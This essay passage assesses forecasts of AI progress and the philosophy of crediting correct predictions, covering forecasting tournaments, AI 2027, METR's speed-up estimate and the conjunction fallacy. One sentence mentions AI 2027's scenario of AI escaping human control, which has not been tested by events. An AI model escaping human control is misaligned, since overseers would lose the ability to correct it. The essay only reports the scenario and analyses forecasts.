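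In both fields, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI specialists may therefore have done better partly because specialists tend to expect their own field to move quickly, and not only because they knew about AI, but two fields are too few to tell.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did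 not beat the trend rule either.

The organizers had also hoped to learn whose views on the long-run risks deserved more trust. They compared forecasters' accuracy on 38 short-run questions with their beliefs about catastrophe by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. Accuracy on these questions therefore gives a decision-maker little basis for choosing between the more worried forecasters and the less worried ones.

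### Earlier contests

Good general forecasters had underestimated AI before. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of several AI tests between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters predicted much lower scores than the models achieved. The AI experts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Their second miss in the same direction suggests that they had learned too little from the first. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, so specialist knowledge was not essential.

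A different Metaculus contest had more mixed results. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the contest, reviewed the 69 questions settled by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Across all the questions, they showed no bias in either direction. The reviewer doubted that some of the computing questions were very relevant to AI, since one concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

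### Moravec and Kurzweil

Two well-known outliers based their forecasts on the growth of computing power. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of a whole brain by comparing the retina with computer programs that did similar work and scaling up the result. He then extended the historical growth of computing power until it reached that level. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes his conclusion that this growth would produce "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010".

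Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure of ten trillion calculations a second in about 2000, earlier than he had predicted, but nobody knew how to make one behave like a person. He was wrong about when machines would do so, but partly right that computing power would be the cause. Later advances depended heavily on it, but they also needed new methods and enormous amounts of data.

The Archive also lists older forecasts that failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. These failures gave later experts a good reason to be sceptical. But the Archive includes only forecasts that failed or are still open, so, like Bezemer's list, it can't be used to work out how often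 such forecasts come true.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, made a similar argument in 1999 and predicted human-level AI by 2029. His book contained many smaller predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil judged 86% of his predictions for 2009 to be correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the same predictions, and the volunteers rated fewer than half as true or nearly true. For the 2019 predictions, the share was about a quarter. Kurzweil was better at forecasting what computers could do than how people would use them. For example, he expected that by 2009 people would write most text by dictating it.

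These grades do not show whether Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is right. It was far from what most experts expected in 1999, and several well-known forecasters now expect human-level AI sooner. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the date, but his record on predictions for 2019 will still be a reason to doubt his descriptions of daily life afterwards.

### Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*

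Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2019 review of superforecasters' methods discussed earlier, published a year-by-year story about AI in August 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*. More than a year before ChatGPT, it described large investments, widespread excitement about chatbots and, later, AI assistants. Some details were wrong. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's system reached a strong human level by late 2022. He also expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories, which has happened far less than he described. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the story because it gives few probabilities.

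Kokotajlo left OpenAI to found the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes companies automating their own AI research during 2027 and soon building systems far more capable than people. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race ahead.

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. The authors later explained that 2027 was their most likely single year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, every other year less, and the 2030s most of the remaining probability. 2027 is then the most likely year, but the forecaster thinks human-level AI will probably arrive later. If it didn't arrive in 2027, that would count against the forecast without refuting it.

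In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the parts of their scenario set in 2025 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change that took ten months in the scenario took about fifteen in reality. They later raised the estimate to 75%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. The best score in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5%, below the 85% they had expected. Most of their descriptions were accurate, including one of AI agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use.

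The forecasters had an obvious interest in the result, although they published a spreadsheet of their quantitative gradings. The result for one item, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, depended heavily on the choice of comparison. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model but only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. A critic could reasonably insist on using the graph, since that was what readers saw.

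A score of 65% or 75% is still good for an outlier forecast of this kind. A forecaster who expected progress to stop in 2025 would have been much less accurate.

### Aschenbrenner and the money spent on AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He extended trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that human-level AI by 2027 was plausible. He also forecast that companies would invest $520 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, reported that spending was on track for $650 billion to $700 billion, 25% to 35% above that forecast. Matthews, who had dismissed such people in 2015, took this as one reason to trust them more.

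The forecast looked extravagant in 2024, so Aschenbrenner deserves credit for it. But it is evidence about how much companies would spend, and only indirectly about what the spending would achieve. A bubble of the kind Steve Keen describes would also produce enormous investment, so the figure barely helps us choose between Keen's account and Aschenbrenner's. Profits and what the new machines can do would be better evidence.

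### A year-ahead survey that did well

People who followed AI closely made quite accurate forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed 421 people's answers to a survey by the website AI Digest. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their median forecasts would probably have seemed extreme to the public.

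| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; an expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
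| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents had an easier task than the tournament participants in 2022. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of three, and a new OpenAI model soon raised the FrontierMath score to 24%, a result the organizers added to the survey a few weeks after it opened. The median forecast was close on most of the tests, but the respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern about threefold.

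Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder forecasts than the others but were no more accurate. Those who expected them later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy, because one of them thinks the tests are a poor measure of real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that this transformation is several decades away. Forecasting 2025 accurately is therefore weak evidence for either man's long-range view.

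### The forecasts that fell behind in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI progress had outpaced many forecasts that had once seemed bold. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted fast progress himself, so he had a reason to welcome this conclusion, but he found that his own forecasts had also been too slow. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% in September.

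Todd's explanation of one of his errors may apply to many superforecasters. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between it and the older, slower trend. The careful forecaster at the toy company did much the same with a promising market test. This caution leads to underestimates whenever the early evidence proves right.

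AI progressed in mathematics faster than almost everyone expected. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

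Company leaders look much worse on AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that grades prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The site marks a forecast as missed if the event hasn't happened by the deadline. Todd looks at how late the events were, and says that those company leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. Both ways of grading are reasonable, because an investor with a loan to repay cares about the deadline, while a government planning for the next decade may not mind a year's delay.

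### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times since *AI 2027*. Its forecasts are for different milestones, so they are not all directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI | 2027 the most likely year, medians later |
| December 2025, Kokotajlo | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Late 2029 |
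| April 2026, Kokotajlo | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026, all the authors | The same | Probably 2027 |

An earlier revision, reported in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, went in the opposite direction, putting autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence in about 2034. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then made the dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, because new models were completing longer coding tasks than expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only a slight further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident because they had better methods.

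The large revision came less than three months later. After three months inside Anthropic, METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

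They tried several ways of forecasting from the new figure. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave the second half of 2027. Extending company staff's own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. They also kept their old model but discarded every simulated future in which AI was not yet speeding up research by 1.7 times. Half of the remaining futures reached the superhuman researcher by February 2027. That last result deserves the least weight, because those futures were extreme outcomes of a model that had just failed for reasons they could not confidently identify.

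They were therefore right to expect AI to speed up its own development, but wrong about how quickly this would happen. If a superhuman researcher does appear in 2027, it would also be a mistake to credit them only with the date they gave in April 2025 and ignore the later dates they gave after that. They have published dated forecasts throughout, so anyone can score the whole series.

Others moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), who hosts a popular podcast on AI, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said this was most of a decade away.

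This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the AI Futures Project relied most on METR's report and Patel cited it too. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies were already describing similar progress.

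### Claims about consequences

The outliers have mostly been right about the pace of progress. Their forecasts about its effects are harder to judge, and the few that can be checked so far have had mixed results. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. AI has become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Todd notes that AI has so far had no large effect on economic growth or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected.

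The AI Digest survey also asked about OpenAI's rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise the rating from medium to high during 2025, and it did. That is some evidence that they underestimated the danger. However, the rating is the company's judgment of what its models could do, so it can change without anyone carrying out an attack.

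The most important claim is that AI will improve itself so quickly that years of progress take only months. According to Anthropic's figures on its own research, reported in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, AI systems completed 26% of the work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. This supports the first step of the argument, that AI can do much of the research, but it doesn't show that the speed-up will keep growing. Scarce computing power or tasks that remain hard to automate could limit it.

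Events also have not tested the claim in *AI 2027* that superhuman AI will change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did, or its scenario in which AI escapes human control. The forecasters' policy proposals are even further from being tested. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build superintelligence before China does, in an effort run by the government. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe. Both expected fast progress, so we cannot judge whose advice is better from how fast progress has been.

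A pause would also make the forecast for 2027 impossible to check, because the forecasters assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development. If governments took their advice to pause and no superhuman AI researcher appeared, nobody could tell whether the pause had prevented it or the forecast had been wrong.

More questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, will say by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

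## Which part of an account earns credit when its prediction comes true

If human-level AI arrives by 2029, many people will say it proves Ray Kurzweil's theory of why technology keeps speeding up. It is natural to think that a theory behind a surprising and correct prediction must have got something right, and philosophers have long argued about how much. Their examples are mostly scientific theories, but the arguments also apply to forecasters.

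### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realists believe that our best theories are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can see. The philosopher Hilary Putnam defended realism as the only view that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle". His critic Larry Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, set out the argument step by step:

1. Theories that are roughly true usually make successful predictions.
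2. Theories whose central terms name real things usually make successful predictions.
3. Scientific theories do make successful predictions.
4. So they are probably roughly true, and their central terms probably name real things.

Laudan accepted only the third step. He objected to the first because nobody had defined "roughly true" well enough to show that a roughly true theory would succeed. A theory might be right in most respects and wrong about everything anyone had tested. He objected to the second by pointing out that Wegener's theory did badly for decades although continents do move, and that most eighteenth-century chemists gave up on atoms.

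He also argued that the conclusion would not follow even if the premises were true, because false theories succeed too. He listed a dozen, including the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, and caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat. His best example was the ether, an invisible material supposed to fill space and carry light. In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a competition. A judge, Siméon Poisson, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow, which he thought absurd. Another judge tested this and found the spot. Physicists still accept the waves, but they gave up the ether in the early twentieth century.

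Some items on Laudan's list are weak. Humoral medicine, for example, never had evidence comparable to a modern theory's. Other philosophers have compiled stronger lists, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reproduces. One of them includes a forecast by a real outlier, the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky. In 1950 he claimed that Venus had burst out of Jupiter as a comet and nearly hit the Earth about 3,500 years ago, and he concluded that it must still be hot. Many astronomers expected a fairly mild planet, but its surface turned out to be hotter than 400°C. The heat comes from a thick atmosphere of carbon dioxide, as the astronomer Rupert Wildt had suggested in 1940, and not from the events Velikovsky described.

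Laudan guessed that for every successful theory we still accept, there were six successful ones that we now reject. Critics have asked how he counted them. Moti Mizrahi collected 124 theories, drew 40 at random and found that scientists still accept 72% of the 40. In *Historical Inductions*, he accuses the pessimists of cherry-picking. His figure proves little, however, because physicists in 1880 would have counted the ether theory as accepted too.

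The philosopher Peter Lewis made a better objection in 2001. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 theories, of which 20 are true. All 20 true theories succeed, but so do 5% of the false ones, or 49 theories. Most successful theories are then false, but success has still raised the probability that a theory is true from 2% to 29%. So success can be evidence for a theory, even though Laudan's list shows that it isn't proof. Similarly, most of the forecasters discussed earlier who called the crash had no insight, although calling it was evidence of insight.

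### Crediting only the parts that did the work

Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos answered Laudan in the 1990s by dividing theories into parts. They argued that a successful prediction supports only the claims scientists needed to derive it. Physicists still use Fresnel's formulas for how much light a surface reflects, but now apply them to electromagnetic fields instead of a vibrating material.

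Peter Vickers has proposed a more exact test. A claim earns no credit for a prediction if it helps to produce it only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. Semmelweis held that decaying animal matter on doctors' hands caused childbed fever. This implies the weaker claim that their hands carried something harmful that chlorinated lime could remove. The weaker claim is enough to predict that washing with chlorinated lime would save lives, so the fall in deaths supports it and gives no extra support to the claim about decay.

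If we keep applying this test, though, we may be left with no explanation, because the weakest claim that implies "washing will save lives" is that washing will save lives. Dean Peters seems right to object that Vickers's approach leaves out how theories connect different facts. A claim that accounts for several separate successes deserves more credit than a restatement of one of them. The claim that there was something harmful on the hands deserves credit because it also explains why the midwives' clinic was safer and why Kolletschka died after a student's knife pricked him.

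Laudan had already seen a problem with this reply. Realists had usually argued that evidence for a theory supports all of it, including its deepest claims about what the world is made of. If evidence supports only some parts of a theory, it may not support those deep claims. This is a serious difficulty for a realist, but not for a government minister, who can use a forecast of war without judging the forecaster's theory of history.

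### Can anyone identify those parts in advance?

We know that the ether was the part to discard because physicists have since discarded it. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *No Refuge for Realism* (2002) that selective credit is unconvincing unless scientists can tell in advance which parts of a theory are idle. His *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) gave three cases in which leading scientists got this wrong.

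- James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations describe electricity and magnetism, insisted that energy could not travel between two bodies without a material to carry it. Physicists kept his equations and dropped the material.
- The biologist August Weismann argued in 1892 that different cells must receive different hereditary material, because otherwise a body could not have different kinds of cell. In fact, nearly all of a person's cells carry the same genes but use different ones.
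- The chemist Antoine Lavoisier could hardly conceive of heat without a fluid that pushed particles apart. Heat is the motion of the particles themselves.

All three treated as indispensable a claim that later scientists rejected. Stanford also suspects that realists' success in sorting old theories is an illusion. They use today's science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its successes, so the two lists are almost bound to agree.

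Psillos replied that scientists can sometimes find the source of a theory's success before a new theory arrives. For example, Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and astronomers had used Newton's law to trace 531 arcseconds of the turn per century to the pull of the other planets (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). About 43 more were unexplained. Einstein treated Newton's law as broadly correct and made sure his own theory gave nearly the same results in ordinary conditions. His theory also explained the remaining 43.

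Psillos is right about this case, but it was unusually easy because astronomers could calculate each planet's effect separately and see what was left over. Maxwell had no such way to test whether he needed the ether.

Some forecasters' accounts can be separated into parts almost as easily as the astronomers' calculation. A reader of Roubini's warnings in 2006 could have crossed out everything about the dollar, and his account of housing would still have implied a recession. Crossing out the war with China in Amalrik's essay would have removed the date and the final shock, but not the argument that the Soviet system was too rigid to last. But Stanford's cases suggest that we shouldn't let the forecaster decide what to cross out. Schiff, for example, would probably have kept his theory of money, the part that cost his clients the most.

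### Predicting a fact and explaining it afterwards

Thousands of people explained the 2008 crisis after it happened, and most of us give them less credit than the few who explained it beforehand. Philosophers disagree about whether we should. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a theory cannot correctly predict something surprising by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientists, because a theory fits a fact equally well whichever came first.

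Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) uses coin tosses to argue that successful predictions deserve extra credit. A man watches 99 tosses, records the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. A woman predicts all hundred results before the first toss, and her first 99 turn out to be right. Their lists are identical, but hardly anyone would trust them equally about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is less than one in a billion billion billion, so the woman almost certainly has some way of knowing how the coin will land.

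A single famous call is much weaker evidence of this kind. If one person in 1,000 could foresee coin tosses, someone who called one toss correctly would have only a 0.2% chance of being that person. After ten correct calls in a row, the chance would be about 50%.

Even a long run of successes doesn't show how a forecaster makes predictions. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, imagines a psychic who makes many exact predictions about a stranger's life, all of them correct. He thinks the stranger would have reasonable support for believing that the psychic is clairvoyant. But the psychic might instead have hired a private detective. The predictions show that she has some source of information, but her account of that source needs separate evidence.

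Explaining a fact afterwards is risky because the explainer can adjust the explanation until it fits. Chemists once believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. When they found that certain substances gained weight as they burned, some suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. People can also try many explanations and report only the one that fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance.

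But evidence that someone used to build a claim can still support it. Deborah Mayo gives the example of a teacher who works out the average of her students' test scores. She built her claim about the average entirely from the scores, and they support it as strongly as any evidence could. Old facts can also favour one theory over another. Astronomers had known for centuries that planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Copernicus needed no special assumption to explain this, because the Earth overtakes other planets as it circles the sun. In Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, astronomers had to add extra circles and adjust their sizes. John Worrall concludes that the date of a discovery matters less than whether a theory needed adjusting to fit it.

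Worrall's view seems right when we can see exactly how an explanation works. We can't do this with most forecasters, so a dated prediction is valuable as proof that they did not adjust their explanation to fit the event. Roger White argues that even well-informed scientists aren't sure how reliable their own methods are, so successful predictions give them evidence about those methods that they could not get by inspecting the theory.

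### Two explanations and one success

Under Bayes' rule, an event favours one explanation over another only if the event was more probable under the first.

Suppose everyone in a town knows the savings bank is in trouble. The accountant says the managers are stealing, and a farmer says the drought has ruined the bank's borrowers. A careful saver gives each explanation a 20% chance and gives 60% to "neither". The bank has a 90% chance of closing this year if either explanation is true, and a 10% chance otherwise. The bank does close this year.

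| Explanation | Before | Chance of closing if true | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The managers are stealing | 20% | 90% | 43% |
| The drought ruined the borrowers | 20% | 90% | 43% |
| Neither | 60% | 10% | 14% |

The overall chance that the bank would close was 42%, with 18 points from theft, 18 from the drought and 6 from everything else. Theft accounts for 18 of the 42 points, or about 43%. The closure is evidence for the accountant's explanation, which is now roughly twice as probable as before. But it is no more probable relative to the farmer's explanation than it was, and it is still more likely to be false than true.

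More successes of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. If the two explanations made the same predictions about ten more events, and all ten happened, the probability of each explanation would approach 50% but could not exceed it. A less dramatic fact could help much more. Suppose the auditors find that most of the farmers had stopped repaying their loans, which had an 80% chance of happening if the drought was the cause and a 20% chance otherwise. The probability of the farmer's explanation would rise to 75% and that of the accountant's would fall to 19%, although the accountant had warned the town.

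It is often hard to say how probable an explanation makes an event. Before the United States and Iran went to war, few people could have said how likely the war would be if a secret alliance of Freemasons and Jesuits were plotting to govern the world, but a believer can easily say 90% now that it has happened. Even if the war doubled the probability of the plot, a one-in-a-million chance would rise only to two in a million.

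### Being right by luck

The accountant had reasons for her forecast that the bank would fail, and it came true, but she may not have known that it would. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a person can have good reasons for a true belief and still be right by luck. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job instead and happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, so his prediction is correct even though he did not know that it would be.

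Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs, even if the person cannot describe that process. Philosophers call this view reliabilism. Goldman also discussed a driver in a district full of fake barn fronts who happens to look at the only real barn. He is right that it is a barn, but he would have said the same of any of the fakes. Someone who predicts a crash every year is in much the same position when one comes.

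So we can ask whether the accountant would have given the same warning if the bank had been sound. Perhaps she suspects all bank managers of theft and would have given it anyway, in which case she was lucky. Or perhaps she had noticed that the bank was paying its bills late, which a bank short of money tends to do whether the cause is theft or drought. Her warning would then rest on a real sign of trouble, although she was wrong about the cause.

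The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed a fire lieutenant whose crew had been spraying water on what looked like a small kitchen fire. The fire did not respond as the lieutenant expected, and the room was too hot and the fire too quiet. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, which muffled its noise. The lieutenant had not suspected that there was a basement, and he credited his decision to a sixth sense. His crew were right to obey him, whether or not they believed in sixth senses.

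Someone with a wrong explanation can still notice trouble reliably if three conditions hold. He noticed the warning sign before settling on the explanation, or at least independently of it. The sign usually appears when trouble is coming and is usually absent when it isn't. And the sign has the same connection with trouble now as it had when he learned to respond to it. A wrong explanation does harm when this last condition fails, because someone who thinks he has a sixth sense won't know that a different kind of building could fool him.

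Reliabilism also faces what philosophers call the generality problem. The accountant's forecast came from noticing late payments, but also from reading bank accounts and suspecting managers. Some of these processes are far more reliable than others. One forecast cannot show which of them to judge her by, but her other forecasts might, especially if she has ever cleared a bank whose managers she disliked.

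### Why people accept the story along with the forecast

Each detail that a forecaster adds to a prediction can only make the whole less likely, although a more detailed story doesn't feel less likely. If a war has a 40% chance, and a particular cause has a 50% chance of being the one that starts it, the chance of a war with that cause is 20%.

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations.

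| What the forecasters judged | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Suspension of relations | 0.14% |
| Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in American oil consumption | 0.22% |
| Dramatic rise in oil prices and 30% fall in consumption | 0.36% |

The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers. The forecasters judged the invasion and suspension together to be more than three times as likely as the suspension alone. This can't be right, because every case of the first is also a case of the second. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, points out that each forecaster saw only one of the statements, which rules out the possibility that they compared the two and read the shorter one as "suspension without an invasion".

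A motive has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank several things he might have done by how likely they were. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When that option also said he had done it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% ranked it above drug addiction.

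The Istanbul forecasters' mistake may have been more useful than it seems. Perhaps 0.47% was reasonable, and the people who said 0.14% had not thought of Poland. An outlier forecaster's story can likewise draw attention to a real danger, which may justify raising the probability of the event. But the event can also happen in other ways, so its probability must be at least as high as the story's. For example, a war must be at least as likely as any one detailed scenario in which it breaks out.

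Explaining or imagining a possibility also makes people more confident that it is true, even when they receive no new evidence. Derek Koehler, who reviewed the experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), argued that people temporarily assume the possibility is true in order to do the task. They then see the evidence in that light, look for more that fits and neglect the alternatives. In one experiment, people who had to explain why risk-takers would make better firefighters believed in the connection more strongly than people who had not explained it.

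Hearing somebody else's explanation has a similar effect. In five experiments reported in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, Tešić and Hahn (2023) found that receiving an explanation made people more confident in a claim and changed how reliable they thought the speaker was. Their confidence in the claim increased most when they had reason to think the speaker unreliable. A little-known contrarian may therefore gain more from offering an explanation than a respected central banker would.

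It can be reasonable to be persuaded by an explanation, since a saver who learns how a drought can ruin a bank has learned something real. But people can be misled when they hear only one explanation. If nobody in the town has thought of the drought, the saver will start with 20% for theft and 80% for "something else", and will probably think the bank has only a 10% chance of closing unless the managers are stealing. When it closes, the same arithmetic puts the accountant's explanation at 69%. The saver has calculated correctly, but hearing the farmer's explanation would lower the figure to 43%.

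## Whether one correct call should raise trust in a thinker's other views

After the savings bank closes, the accountant's neighbours may start asking her about their pensions, the next election and perhaps their health. They can use her as a source of ideas and check her reasons, or they can defer to her probabilities, which takes much more trust. If they defer when she gives the pension fund a 40% chance of failing, they move their own estimate towards 40% because the figure is hers, without judging her argument.

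### The correct contrarian cluster

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and was one of the first people to warn that AI might wipe out humanity, once suggested a way to find dissenters worth listening to. Yudkowsky's *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009) has an argument in four steps:

1. Some people are generally more willing to dissent, so someone who holds one contrarian view is more likely than average to hold others.
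2. Some of these people dissent because they have examined the question carefully, and others because they like dissenting.
3. A few controversial questions have clear answers, which he called "slam-dunks". Contrarians who get these right probably belong to the careful group.
4. Careful people are careful about other subjects too, so their opinions on unsettled questions deserve attention.

His three clear answers were that God does not exist, that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, and that philosophical zombies are impossible. (In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a person but has no consciousness.) He imagined asking ten thousand educated people about a long list of contrarian views. If those who gave all three answers were much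 more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, he would look into cold fusion. He had not heard of anyone doing such a survey.

The first step is probably right. Yudkowsky could not cite an experiment, but psychologists have often found that people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others. But views also cluster because people pick them up from the same friends and books. Peter Schiff's love of gold and his distrust of central banks both come from the Austrian school, so they should not count as two separate signs of good or bad judgment.

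The second step also seems right. Yudkowsky distinguishes people who accept many-worlds because they have studied the physics from people who like the idea of a world where Jesus is Batman.

The third step is the weakest, because somebody has to decide which answers are clear. One reader asked how many-worlds could be a clear answer for people who can't follow the mathematics. Yudkowsky replied that the answers had to be true but didn't have to be easy. But then whoever writes the test must already know the answers to questions that divide experts. Even people who accept many-worlds disagree about how certain it is. In the comments on Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a former professional physicist called it unambiguously correct. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought it very likely, but said Yudkowsky was wrong to compare it to the fact that the Earth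 goes round the sun.

A test of whether a thinker is right can easily become a test of whether they agree with the test's author. In *Look for Lone Correct Contrarians*, the pseudonymous blogger Gram_Stone (2016) describes coming across an Amazon reviewer who thought the benefits of nuclear power far outweighed its risks and took evolutionary psychology seriously. Gram_Stone felt the reviewer was a kindred spirit and wrote to praise them for reaching so many correct contrarian conclusions. The reviewer, it turned out, had already bought a book of Yudkowsky's essays on a friend's advice. Gram_Stone had found someone with similar opinions but had no independent evidence that those opinions were right.

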